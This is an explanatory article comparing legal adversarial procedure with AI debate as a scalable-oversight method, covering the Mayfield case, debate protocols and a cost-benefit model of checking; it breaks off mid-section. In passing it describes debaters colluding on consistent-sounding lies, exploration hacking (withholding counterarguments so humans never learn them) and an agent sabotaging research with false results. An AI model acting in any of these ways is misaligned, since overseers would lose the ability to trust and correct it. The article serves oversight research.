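# When adversarial checking fails because neither side verifies

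## How adversarial checking is meant to work

Adversarial checking relies on two parties with opposed interests to expose each other's errors before a judge. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and many other countries settle disputed facts this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have been developing a version called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Both versions work only if at least one party finds the other's errors, and sometimes neither does.

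A fingerprint case from 2004 shows how a false claim can get past both sides. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people, the FBI matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second FBI examiner and a unit chief agreed with the match. Mayfield, under arrest, denied that the print was his, and the judge ordered the government to give a copy to an outside expert. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), Mayfield's lawyers picked the expert, Kenneth Moses, from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. Both sides accepted a late change that formally made Moses the court's expert. On May 19 he testified that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. Gische's *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a set of slides from the FBI Laboratory,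 describes his role as "Defense expert verified identification". The same day he testified, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and five days later it withdrew the match.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed a version for AI systems. They wanted to help people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard to judge directly, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

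Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska. The other answers Bali, which is ahead because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a point simple enough for the judge to settle, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and their formal results suggest that a limited judge could in principle settle questions much harder than it could answer alone.

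In this scheme, the judge can learn from a debater's silence. In another of their games, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge and cannot fake it. If one debater asserts that a certain pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the other can reveal it and win immediately. A debater who doesn't reveal the pixel therefore concedes that the assertion is true. This inference is sound because both debaters are looking at the photograph, but silence from a debater who had never looked would not be evidence for the assertion.

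*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as "one of the primary approaches" to scalable oversight. Researchers run debates with either human or AI judges, and the choice of judge seems to matter a good deal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two equally capable AI systems debated ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges improved their answers after a debate, while weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain and in some settings got worse.

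A simpler form keeps the judge but replaces one debater with a critic, an AI system that reviews another system's answer and either agrees with it or objects. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI argues for its answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the critic form. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's stance or argument, and its verdict serves as the reward label for the stronger model's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) likewise has a weaker judge supervise a stronger model during training. Missed errors matter more in this setting because training on the verdict rewards the model for making them.

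### The same idea in court

In adversarial procedure, the parties find and present the evidence, and the judge decides the case on that evidence. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) describes judges in common-law countries as neutral referees who do not investigate.

In the inquisitorial procedure traditional in France and Italy, the judge directs the search for evidence and questions the witnesses, while the lawyers play a more reactive part. Most legal systems mix inquisitorial and adversarial procedure.

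The adversarial system assumes that competition is the best way to the truth, according to *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (2018), a teaching module from the UN's crime office, UNODC. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court called it the "very premise" of criminal justice that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" will best convict the guilty and free the innocent. The Court said in *United States v. Cronic* (1984) that the process becomes "presumptively unreliable" if a defence lawyer entirely fails to put the prosecution's case through "meaningful adversarial testing".

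*Cronic* also holds that a trial can be truly adversarial even if the defence lawyer made demonstrable errors. A lawyer who fights hard on ten points but accepts a false eleventh without question has not failed entirely. The client can still complain about that mistake, but must generally show how it undermined the finding of guilt.

The parties can't count on the judge to raise what they miss, either. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had ordered a new trial on a ground the prisoner never raised. Courts "call balls and strikes", the justices wrote, and don't get a turn at bat. Six months later, in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), they reversed the same appeals court for the same fault and repeated the rule that "points not argued will not be considered", which they said distinguishes adversarial from inquisitorial justice. Both rulings concern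 legal claims and issues, and a trial judge remains free to disbelieve a witness. Still, there are few other ways to discover an error that neither party raises.

Irving and colleagues compare their debate scheme to legal argument, because experts in court also explain themselves to judges and juries who know nothing of the field. They suggest that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. They also note that a lawyer must argue the client's side, whereas two AI debaters may choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same answer.

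Both designs rely on the same reasoning. Each side benefits from the other's errors, so each will look for them, and whatever survives is probably true. The weak step is the inference that a side will look for errors because it benefits from them.

### Verifying and contesting

Verifying a claim means testing it against something other than the word of the person or system that made it. Someone can contest a claim, or argue against it, without having verified it. People tend to confuse the two because in a well-run trial or debate, the arguments against a claim come from verifying it.

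In the Mayfield case, one side contested the fingerprint match without verifying it, and the examiner who checked it did not contest it. On May 17 Mayfield's lawyers challenged the match, citing newspaper reports that the Spanish police doubted it. The reports were grounds for suspicion but not a test of the print, and the judge answered that he had no affidavit from any Spanish authority. Two days later Moses compared the two prints, found 16 corresponding points and agreed with the FBI, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The match was wrong, so Moses's check had missed an error that the lawyers had rightly contested.

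Contesting a claim without verifying it can just as easily protect an error. In a California family case, one lawyer cited court decisions that did not exist, and the other side eventually said so. According to the law firm AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, the first lawyer replied by calling the cases "legitimate" and blaming her opponent's "inadequate database searches", though she cannot have found them in any law report herself. Her reply was an unfounded objection, an attack on a correct claim for a fault it does not have. The opposite lapse is unchecked agreement, which means accepting a claim without verifying it. To a judge, it looks the same as agreement after a careful check.

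A judge who sees only the argument has trouble telling these apart. Irving and colleagues concede that their own game has this problem, since debating whether a coin came up heads isn't useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### When a check is worth making

A small model helps to sort out when a party will bother to verify. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented dollar figures. One party faces a claim made by the other. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, g the gain from exposing it, and c the cost of checking. The party checks when

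p × d × g > c

Suppose catching a wrong claim is worth $2,000 (g), a check catches 90% of wrong claims (d), and each check costs $60 (c). If one claim in twenty is wrong (p = 5%), a check is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $90 on average, which is more than it costs. If one claim in a hundred is wrong, the same check is worth only $18. A conscientious lawyer on a fixed budget would then leave that claim unchecked and spend the $60 elsewhere.

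Suppose the other side responds by taking care when it expects a check and growing careless when it doesn't. While the error rate p is high, checks are worth their cost, so the party checks and the other side becomes careful. Then p falls, checks are no longer worth their cost, and the other side grows careless again. The error rate settles near c/(d × g), the value at which checking breaks even, which here is $60/$1,800, or about 3.3%. Errors never reach zero, because a party that found none would have no reason to keep checking. About ten of every 300 claims are wrong, and even if the party checked all 300, a check that catches nine errors in ten would miss about one of them.

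An odd consequence is that heavier penalties for careless claims don't lower the 3.3%. They keep the other side careful with fewer checks, so the checking party does less of it, and p stays where it was. What moves p is the checking party's own position: halve the cost of a check and the error rate halves too. (This assumes that care and carelessness straddle the break-even rate. If even careless work goes wrong less than 3.3% of the time, nobody checks at all.)

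Under the inequality, adversarial checking can fail for three reasons: a party has too little to gain from checking, checking takes too many resources or the party can't get what it needs to check, or the check can't detect the error.

The gain from checking can be too small because the claim looks safe. A party decides whether to check based on its own estimate of p, which can fall even when nobody has checked. The Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how an invented court case gains credibility with each legal document it enters, because every reader assumes that an earlier one looked it up. The gain can also be small because the judge doesn't act on what the party finds. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, decided in May 2026, one side's lawyer found a fictitious case in the other side's brief and promptly told the trial judge, who relied on a nonexistent case anyway. The California Court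 of Appeal reversed the ruling, so the check did help, but only after the expense of an appeal. Bluffing also weakens the incentive to check. Objecting without checking takes almost no effort, and where a judge can't tell such an objection from a well-founded one, a party may get some of g while avoiding all of c.

Lack of time and lack of access are plainer reasons why a checker fails to verify. *Cronic* describes *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), in which a lawyer from out of state appeared on the morning of a capital trial with no time to prepare and went ahead with whatever help the local bar could give. The justices presumed the defence ineffective without asking how well he had performed, because no lawyer could have investigated anything in the time available. Moses had limited access to evidence. He worked from a digital image and had only Mayfield's prints to compare it with, while the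 Spanish police had Daoud's on file from an immigration matter.

A check that can't detect the error is the most dangerous case, because it leaves everyone more confident. If a party checks a claim with the tool that produced it, the tool will probably repeat its mistake, and d falls towards zero. If d is 0.02, a $60 check returns only $40 on average, even when the claim is certain to be wrong. A party that believes its d is still 0.9 will check anyway and find nothing. With p at 5%, a clean result lowers the chance of an error to about 0.5% if d really is 0.9, but only to 4.9% if d is 0.02. The judge hears the same report in both cases, that the other side checked and found no fault.

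Two parties have a shared blind spot when they miss an error because they have the same source, tool or training. Something like this happened with the Madrid print. Ten of the points that FBI examiners used to identify Mayfield were later used to identify Daoud, and that rare resemblance misled three experienced FBI examiners as well as Moses. The error could still be detected. The Spanish laboratory, which had no earlier match of its own to defend, reported a negative result in April and later found differences between the prints that it could not reconcile. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that a more rigorous examination would have prevented the mistake.

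Both sides of an AI debate may miss the same errors, because Irving and colleagues planned to train the debaters by self-play, with a system arguing against a copy of itself. A copy can still be a useful opponent. Copies of the Go program AlphaZero find good replies to each other's moves, and a copy rewarded for objecting may well bring up a flaw that the first had an incentive to leave out. But if neither copy can recognize that a claim is false, the reward doesn't help. Researchers can measure how often different AI models make the same mistake. In the cost-benefit model, a larger reward is a poor substitute for a different checking method. If the chance of an error (p) is 5% and a check has a 2% chance of detecting it (d = 0.02), the gain from exposing an error would have to rise from $2,000 to more than $60,000 before the $60 check paid for itself, and the check would still miss 98 of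 every 100 errors.

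## What the theory of AI debate assumes about the opponent

The theory of AI debate assumes a diligent opponent, though no rule requires the opponent to look for errors. Its proofs describe optimal play, in which a debater finds the flaw in a false argument whenever doing so would win. In practice, developers have to train a debater to behave this way. Even that may not be enough, because an opponent can search as hard as possible and still not find the flaw in some false arguments. Much of the theory written since 2020 is about finding debate rules that work despite such arguments.

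### Optimal play

The central theorem of Irving and colleagues is about how much optimal play by two debaters can help a weak judge. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem states that for every PSPACE question, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer, provided that both debaters play optimally for a polynomial number of turns.

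The proof builds up from short debates. Suppose Alice, the usual name for the first debater, makes one argument x in answer to a question q. Bob makes one reply y, and the judge H decides. Alice can win with optimal play if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

The condition covers every possible reply, but the judge reads only one. Bob's reply can stand in for the others only if Bob would have found a refutation if one existed. Longer debates alternate "there is" and "for every" many times, and the judge depends on Bob in the same way at each turn.

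Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,048,576 (2^20). The true number is 82,025, and Alice claims 82,026. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. At least one of the two counts is false, and Bob has to point to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one number is left. The judge only has to test whether it is prime, but Bob has to know at every round which of Alice's counts is wrong. If Alice always hid the extra prime in just one half, Bob would reach it by guessing about once in a million debates.

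The proof doesn't need to assume separately that Bob is diligent. Debate is a zero-sum game that he wins by pointing to the false half, and an optimal player makes winning moves by definition. The debaters also have unlimited computing power, so in the previous section's checking model, a check takes no effort and always finds the error.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with an opponent almost as good as the theory assumes. Two players saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in all. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. With the debate, the truthful player won on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to commit to one false digit in advance. Each player chose its moves by searching through 10,000 simulated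 continuations with full access to the judge, rather than by learning to debate. The result is good evidence that truth has an advantage when both sides search hard, but it leaves open whether training would produce debaters that search this hard.

Irving and colleagues described several ways debate could fail to keep debaters honest. Two debaters could learn to be honest and then, with no lies to catch, forget how to point them out. One of them could then win for a while by lying again. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always. A debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, though self-play keeps the two equally strong. The researchers also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to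 refute". Two years later, the main problem in the theory was that a debater could discover a lie without being able to refute it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics puzzles in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

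A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a suitable number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could reliably tell which, here and each time the range is split again, could factor the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that. The honest debater can only reply that at least one of the claims is wrong, without knowing which.

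An honest debater can say that a dishonest argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest proof. The judge then hears a long argument from one side and this claim from the other, which may be a correct inference or an unfounded objection. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step in the honest argument is sound and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

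Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest ones. In their recipe for dishonest arguments of this kind, the debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. The debater ends up either defending something true or collecting enough false premises to support almost anything. Long honest arguments are fragile too, because in the ones they tried to write out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

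This is a different failure from unchecked agreement. The opponent is motivated, has looked, and is sure that an error exists, but has almost no chance of finding it. More reward won't change that, and neither will more effort unless it is enormous. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through its steps would find any flaw it has. The argument must therefore either be short or be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong.

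### Making the opponent's task easier

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her complete argument. In the version that relies least on the judge, Bob then names the location of one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. Alice can't keep splitting a claim into new and harder pieces, because she has already written them all down. The honest debater wins with roughly the effort needed to solve the problem being debated, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. A person supervising an AI that drafts contracts would read a handful of sentences instead of the whole contract.

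Bob still has to read all of Alice's work. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and for each study she estimates how likely a person is to say that it has a clear flaw. Bob examines each decision and may stop the process at any of them. If Bob stops at a study to which Alice gave a 75% chance, human raters look at it, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. This version also requires that small errors in the estimates not add up to a large error in the final answer.

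The plan for using such a system after training depends even more on Bob checking carefully. No human takes part at that stage, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If training produced a Bob that seldom checked, it would often accept Alice's output without checking it, and no later step would reveal this.

The method also covers fewer questions than the original debate, because it needs an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. For a piece of software, that means documentation explaining how and why every part of the code works.

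In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues bring back the splitting and change Bob's task. Alice, now the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she predicts the direction of Bob's error correctly, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the error.

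Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does the same in the next round, Bob will be off by about one point. Hiding a flaw so well that neither side can find it protected Alice in the original game, but here it gains her almost nothing, and Bob wins.

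The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many sub-claims probabilities that are slightly too low. The theorem therefore covers honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the conclusion would take errors in a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof is much less stable because one wrong step can ruin it, and its ρ equals the number of steps. One proposal for mathematics is to have debaters supply proofs that a computer can check.

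What the theorem promises about Bob is weaker than it may sound. For every strategy that Alice might adopt, some Bob exists for which

Alice's expected payoff ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim and η is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. An honest Alice with a stable argument can secure at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Lying therefore pays less on average, but only against a Bob suited to the particular Alice. The proof constructs that Bob by a procedure which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say "cannot be run", because each step uses the true answers. It shows that a good enough opponent of limited size exists, and leaves training to find it. The size also grows steeply with the number of sub-claims per split. The formula contains a factor of about 33,000 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. An earlier version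 of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect; the version of July 2026 fixes the error.

### An opponent that only has to sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure. Alice again splits the claim and states which sub-claims are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors among them, using fractional block sensitivity, which plays the same role as ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. At the end, a human judges the one small claim that remains.

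Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she calls supportive don't support it, so checking one of them at random catches the lie at least one time in four. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. Alice loses for relying on such a delicate argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and 300 runs catch it about 99% of the time.

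Bob can choose the sample using only Alice's stated answers and the structure of the argument, without knowing which sub-claim is false. In principle an ordinary program could play this part, since it requires neither a wish to win nor an opinion about the subject. The human judge then verifies the sampled claim directly. This is close to the random search that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would have to fall back on, with an added rule that excludes arguments for which that search would fail.

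In prover-estimator debate, for every dishonest Alice there is some Bob who wins on average over many questions, but different Alices may require different Bobs. With the block-sensitivity protocol, a single Bob wins with high probability against every dishonest Alice on each individual question. Following this protocol's rules honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. A trained Bob would need to learn one strategy instead of a new answer to each new kind of deception, which should be easier. An observer can also check whether Bob sampled as the rules require, so nobody needs to trust Bob's insight.

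| Protocol | What the opponent must do | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Identify the false part at every turn | Any PSPACE question, if the debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Read the whole argument and name a wrong step | Questions with a complete argument that people could check |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth | Stable arguments, on average over questions |
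| Block-sensitivity debate (2026) | Reject over-sensitive arguments and sample from the rest | Stable arguments, on every question |

Debate still can't reliably check delicate arguments, and a lower bound in the same paper suggests that better rules won't help much. For arguments that split into sub-claims in this way, any protocol that can consult human judgement but not inspect how it works needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find a flaw reliably, even if Bob is tireless and perfectly honest. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is about 64 judgements. If each claim instead depended on 99 sub-claims that all had to be true, it would be about 970,000.

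*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent. A single AI proves its answer to the judge through a series of questions and replies. This method, too, covers a limited range of problems. Either the answer must stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong, or those judgements must have a simple algebraic structure.

### What training would have to achieve

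Even if a debate protocol makes diligence the winning strategy, the models still have to learn that strategy in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in the paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent by prover-estimator debate and continues the training while the agent is in use.

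One safety argument for AI debate rests on four main claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. The others are that debaters in such a state seldom give wrong answers, that this stays true in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Only the first claim concerns whether the opponent really looks for flaws, and it is hard to establish. Developers can see when further training stops bringing improvement, but that is evidence only of a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help. Two debaters that never check each other's claims might settle into a local equilibrium if learning to check takes more than a small change.

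A capable model might also hold back on purpose. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. One of their examples is a debater that leaves out good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them. To a judge, this debater would look like one that had checked and found nothing. The argument from incentives also fails here, because the debater chooses to forgo a reward it could earn.

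Their sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze the prover and give the estimator extra adversarial training. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and see how much reward a proper search would have found. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to get such guarantees and expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals.

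Human judgement has to be good as well. They argue that random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. They don't think a developer could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques.

### When debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

Most of the theory analyses debaters that already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn this. In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question and argues for the answer, and a responder replies. The debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

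One result from Lechner and colleagues bears directly on diligence. Suppose a trainer scores responders by how many rounds they would lose in the worst case. In the worst case the proposer is always right and argues irrefutably, so every responder loses every round. By that measure all responders are equally good, including one that always goes along with the proposer. But in an example the paper constructs, the proposer starts one time in four with the wrong answer and an argument whose success depends entirely on the reply. The obliging responder gives the reply that supports the argument, so the proposer never loses, never changes its answer, and is wrong in every round that follows.

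The remedy is to count only the losses that the responder could have avoided, a quantity called regret. In the same example, a responder that minimizes regret opposes every answer without verifying any of them, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 however long the debates go on. Opposing every answer works here because the judge always rules correctly when the proposer has both the right answer and the right argument for it. This protection would be lost if an unfounded objection could mislead the judge.

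Debaters can sometimes learn more by cooperating than by opposing each other, even with the better objective. In a second constructed example, opposed debaters that minimize regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments and replies based on what the verdict will teach them. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore this kind of training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the truth, and debate exists because developers can't assume AI systems have that goal. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could collude on consistent-sounding lies.

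Wrong verdicts do disproportionate harm. On some problems where the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, a judge that gives k wrong verdicts causes every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With d = 20 and k = 100, debate would produce on the order of 2,000 mistakes, while ordinary online learning would produce closer to 100 or 200. These are worst cases on problems built to be difficult, so they don't predict how often real training would go wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that a mostly reliable judge will produce mostly reliable debaters.

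### Planted errors on blockchains

Blockchain designers have met the same problem with money at stake. In a blockchain such as Bitcoin, computers called miners add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger and are supposed to verify the blocks that others add. Verifying takes computing power, and Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* that Ethereum's miners earned nothing for it. A rational miner therefore has good reason to accept blocks without checking them, a problem that Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named the verifier's dilemma.

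Disputes over large computations can follow nearly the same course as the prime-counting debate. A solver posts a result, a challenger disputes it, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single step that the network can check with little computation. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) adds rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. But rewards alone don't keep challengers looking for errors when solvers are nearly always right, because the challengers seldom earn anything.

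Truebit, a project founded by Teutsch, planned to solve this by planting errors. The protocol would occasionally make a solver submit a wrong answer and pay a large prize to whoever caught it.

In the checking model, planted errors raise p, the chance that a claim is wrong. With the earlier figures, if the protocol plants errors in 4% of claims, a $60 check is worth $72 on average even when the other side makes no mistakes. Planting an error in one claim in a thousand and paying $80,000 for catching it would also make a check worth $72. Checking then continues even when the other side is careful, so genuine errors can fall below the 3.3% at which they would otherwise settle.

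Planting errors is a way to measure d, the chance that a check finds an error, though it doesn't improve d. Whoever planted the errors knows where they are and can count how many the checkers catch. The measurement is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Checkers who share a blind spot could catch every planted error and still miss the real ones.

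## Comparing trials run by the parties with trials run by the judge

If an opponent can't be relied on to look for errors, the judge could look instead, as in inquisitorial procedure. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades, many of them without data, about whether this procedure finds the truth more often than the adversarial one. For example, Walpin (2003), a New York litigator, defended American trials as "logically superior" and, in his own experience, the most likely to do justice.

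The economist Gordon Tullock took the opposite view. *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* (Zywicki, 2007) recounts that he imagined an American case in which each side supplies 45% of the resources and the government 10%. Because one side deserves to lose, its 45% goes into misleading the court. For a judge-run trial, he supposed that the government supplies 90% and each side 5%, so only 5% goes into misleading the court. Yet he conceded that his faith in European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

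Tullock's arithmetic also leaves out differences in what the litigants and the judge know. A litigant may know better than any judge where the other side's case is weak, or may not know at all.

### A fact that one side wants to hide

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested how much this matters. In laboratory experiments that ran for several years, two participants played the parties to a dispute and a third played the referee who decided it. One party, "Mr. Wrong", held a discrediting fact that would show he ought to lose to the other, "Mr. Right".

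In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the search for facts and their presentation, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the search and made the decision, while the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. Block and colleagues also varied what Mr. Right knew. With "private" information, only Mr. Wrong knew about the discrediting fact, while with "correlated" information, Mr. Right had a clue to what it was. They then compared the procedures on revelation (whether the hidden fact came out) and on the accuracy of the referee's decision.

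The inquisitorial procedure did better on both measures when the information was private, but the adversarial procedure did better on both when Mr. Right had a clue.

This is probably because an opponent with no hint of a hidden fact doesn't know what to ask. In the adversarial version, only Mr. Right has both a reason and the power to question Mr. Wrong, so the fact stays hidden. A referee in charge of the search has no hint either, but can question both parties until the story makes sense. A clue gives Mr. Right a place to start, and he already has a stake in the answer. In a judge-run hearing, the same clue helps only if the referee gets it from Mr. Right and follows it up.

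The earlier checking model gives the same result. Suppose one opponent in five is hiding something, in one of 20 possible places, and exposing it is worth $2,000. A question about a single place costs $60 to prepare. Without a hint, the question is worth 0.2 × 1/20 × $2,000 = $20, so the party doesn't ask it. A hint that narrows the search to two places raises the question's value to $200.

The experiments are heavily simplified, since each dispute depended on a single fact. American civil courts also try to supply the missing clue through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The results suggest that disclosure rules like these may matter as much as who asks the questions.

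*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) compared the facts that investigators found and passed on when they worked for one side and when they worked for the court. Zywicki concludes from this research that lawyers with a weak case work harder than judges do, and that judges tend to stop searching once they think they know enough. In Zywicki's account, partisan lawyers are especially good at finding facts that are hard to discover, but otherwise they don't systematically find more. This fits the results of Block and colleagues if "hard to discover" means that a fact takes effort to find, rather than that the opponent is concealing it. Zywicki adds that more facts don't help if they leave the outcome unchanged.

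Some laboratory results favour adversarial procedure more clearly. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) had either one person or two present the facts of a case, and found that decision makers' initial bias affected their verdicts less when two people presented them. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses produced enough truthful testimony to improve jurors' decisions. The experts told the truth even more often when they faced penalties for lying or the threat that someone would verify their statements.

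### What a judge should infer from silence

If the decisive fact is never revealed, the judge has to decide without it. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin argues that the adversarial procedure is strictly superior even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. His argument depends on what the arbitrator can infer when a party that probably has evidence produces none.

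Suppose, for example, that a buyer says a machine is faulty, the seller says it is sound, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The seller has a 90% chance of holding test results that settle the question, and the buyer has a 30% chance. Neither can forge results, but each shows them only if they help its case. If neither side shows any, the judge should suspect the seller, who could usually have proved that a sound machine was sound. A judge who rules for the buyer whenever both are silent is wrong only if the machine is sound and the seller has no results, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases.

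Suppose an arbitrator investigates alone and has a 60% chance of finding the results, the average of the parties' chances. In the other 40% of cases the arbitrator has to guess, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 20%. The adversarial procedure is more accurate here because one party is better informed than the other and the judge knows which. If both parties had a 60% chance, the two procedures would be equally accurate. And if the judge believed that the seller had a 90% chance when the true figure was 30%, ruling against silent sellers would be wrong in 35% of all cases.

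In *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) examined the laboratory hearings in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. The referees did not reason as Shin's theory supposes. Those who had run the search themselves decided more accurately than those who had only listened to the parties. The passive referees were also more likely to split the stake equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole had predicted in 1999.

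An equal split gives Mr. Wrong half of a stake he should have lost, even though it may look cautious. It also gives a party with a damaging secret a good reason to keep quiet. The finding is a concern for AI debate too, where the judge is supposed to treat an unanswered claim as conceded. People may seldom make that inference, even if it is sound in theory.

### Models that reach different answers

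Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure always does better. In their model, the parties have better information and the judge is neutral. Each party presents the piece of evidence that helps it most, and an adversarial court bases its decision on the difference between the two. An inquisitorial judge averages a sample of the evidence.

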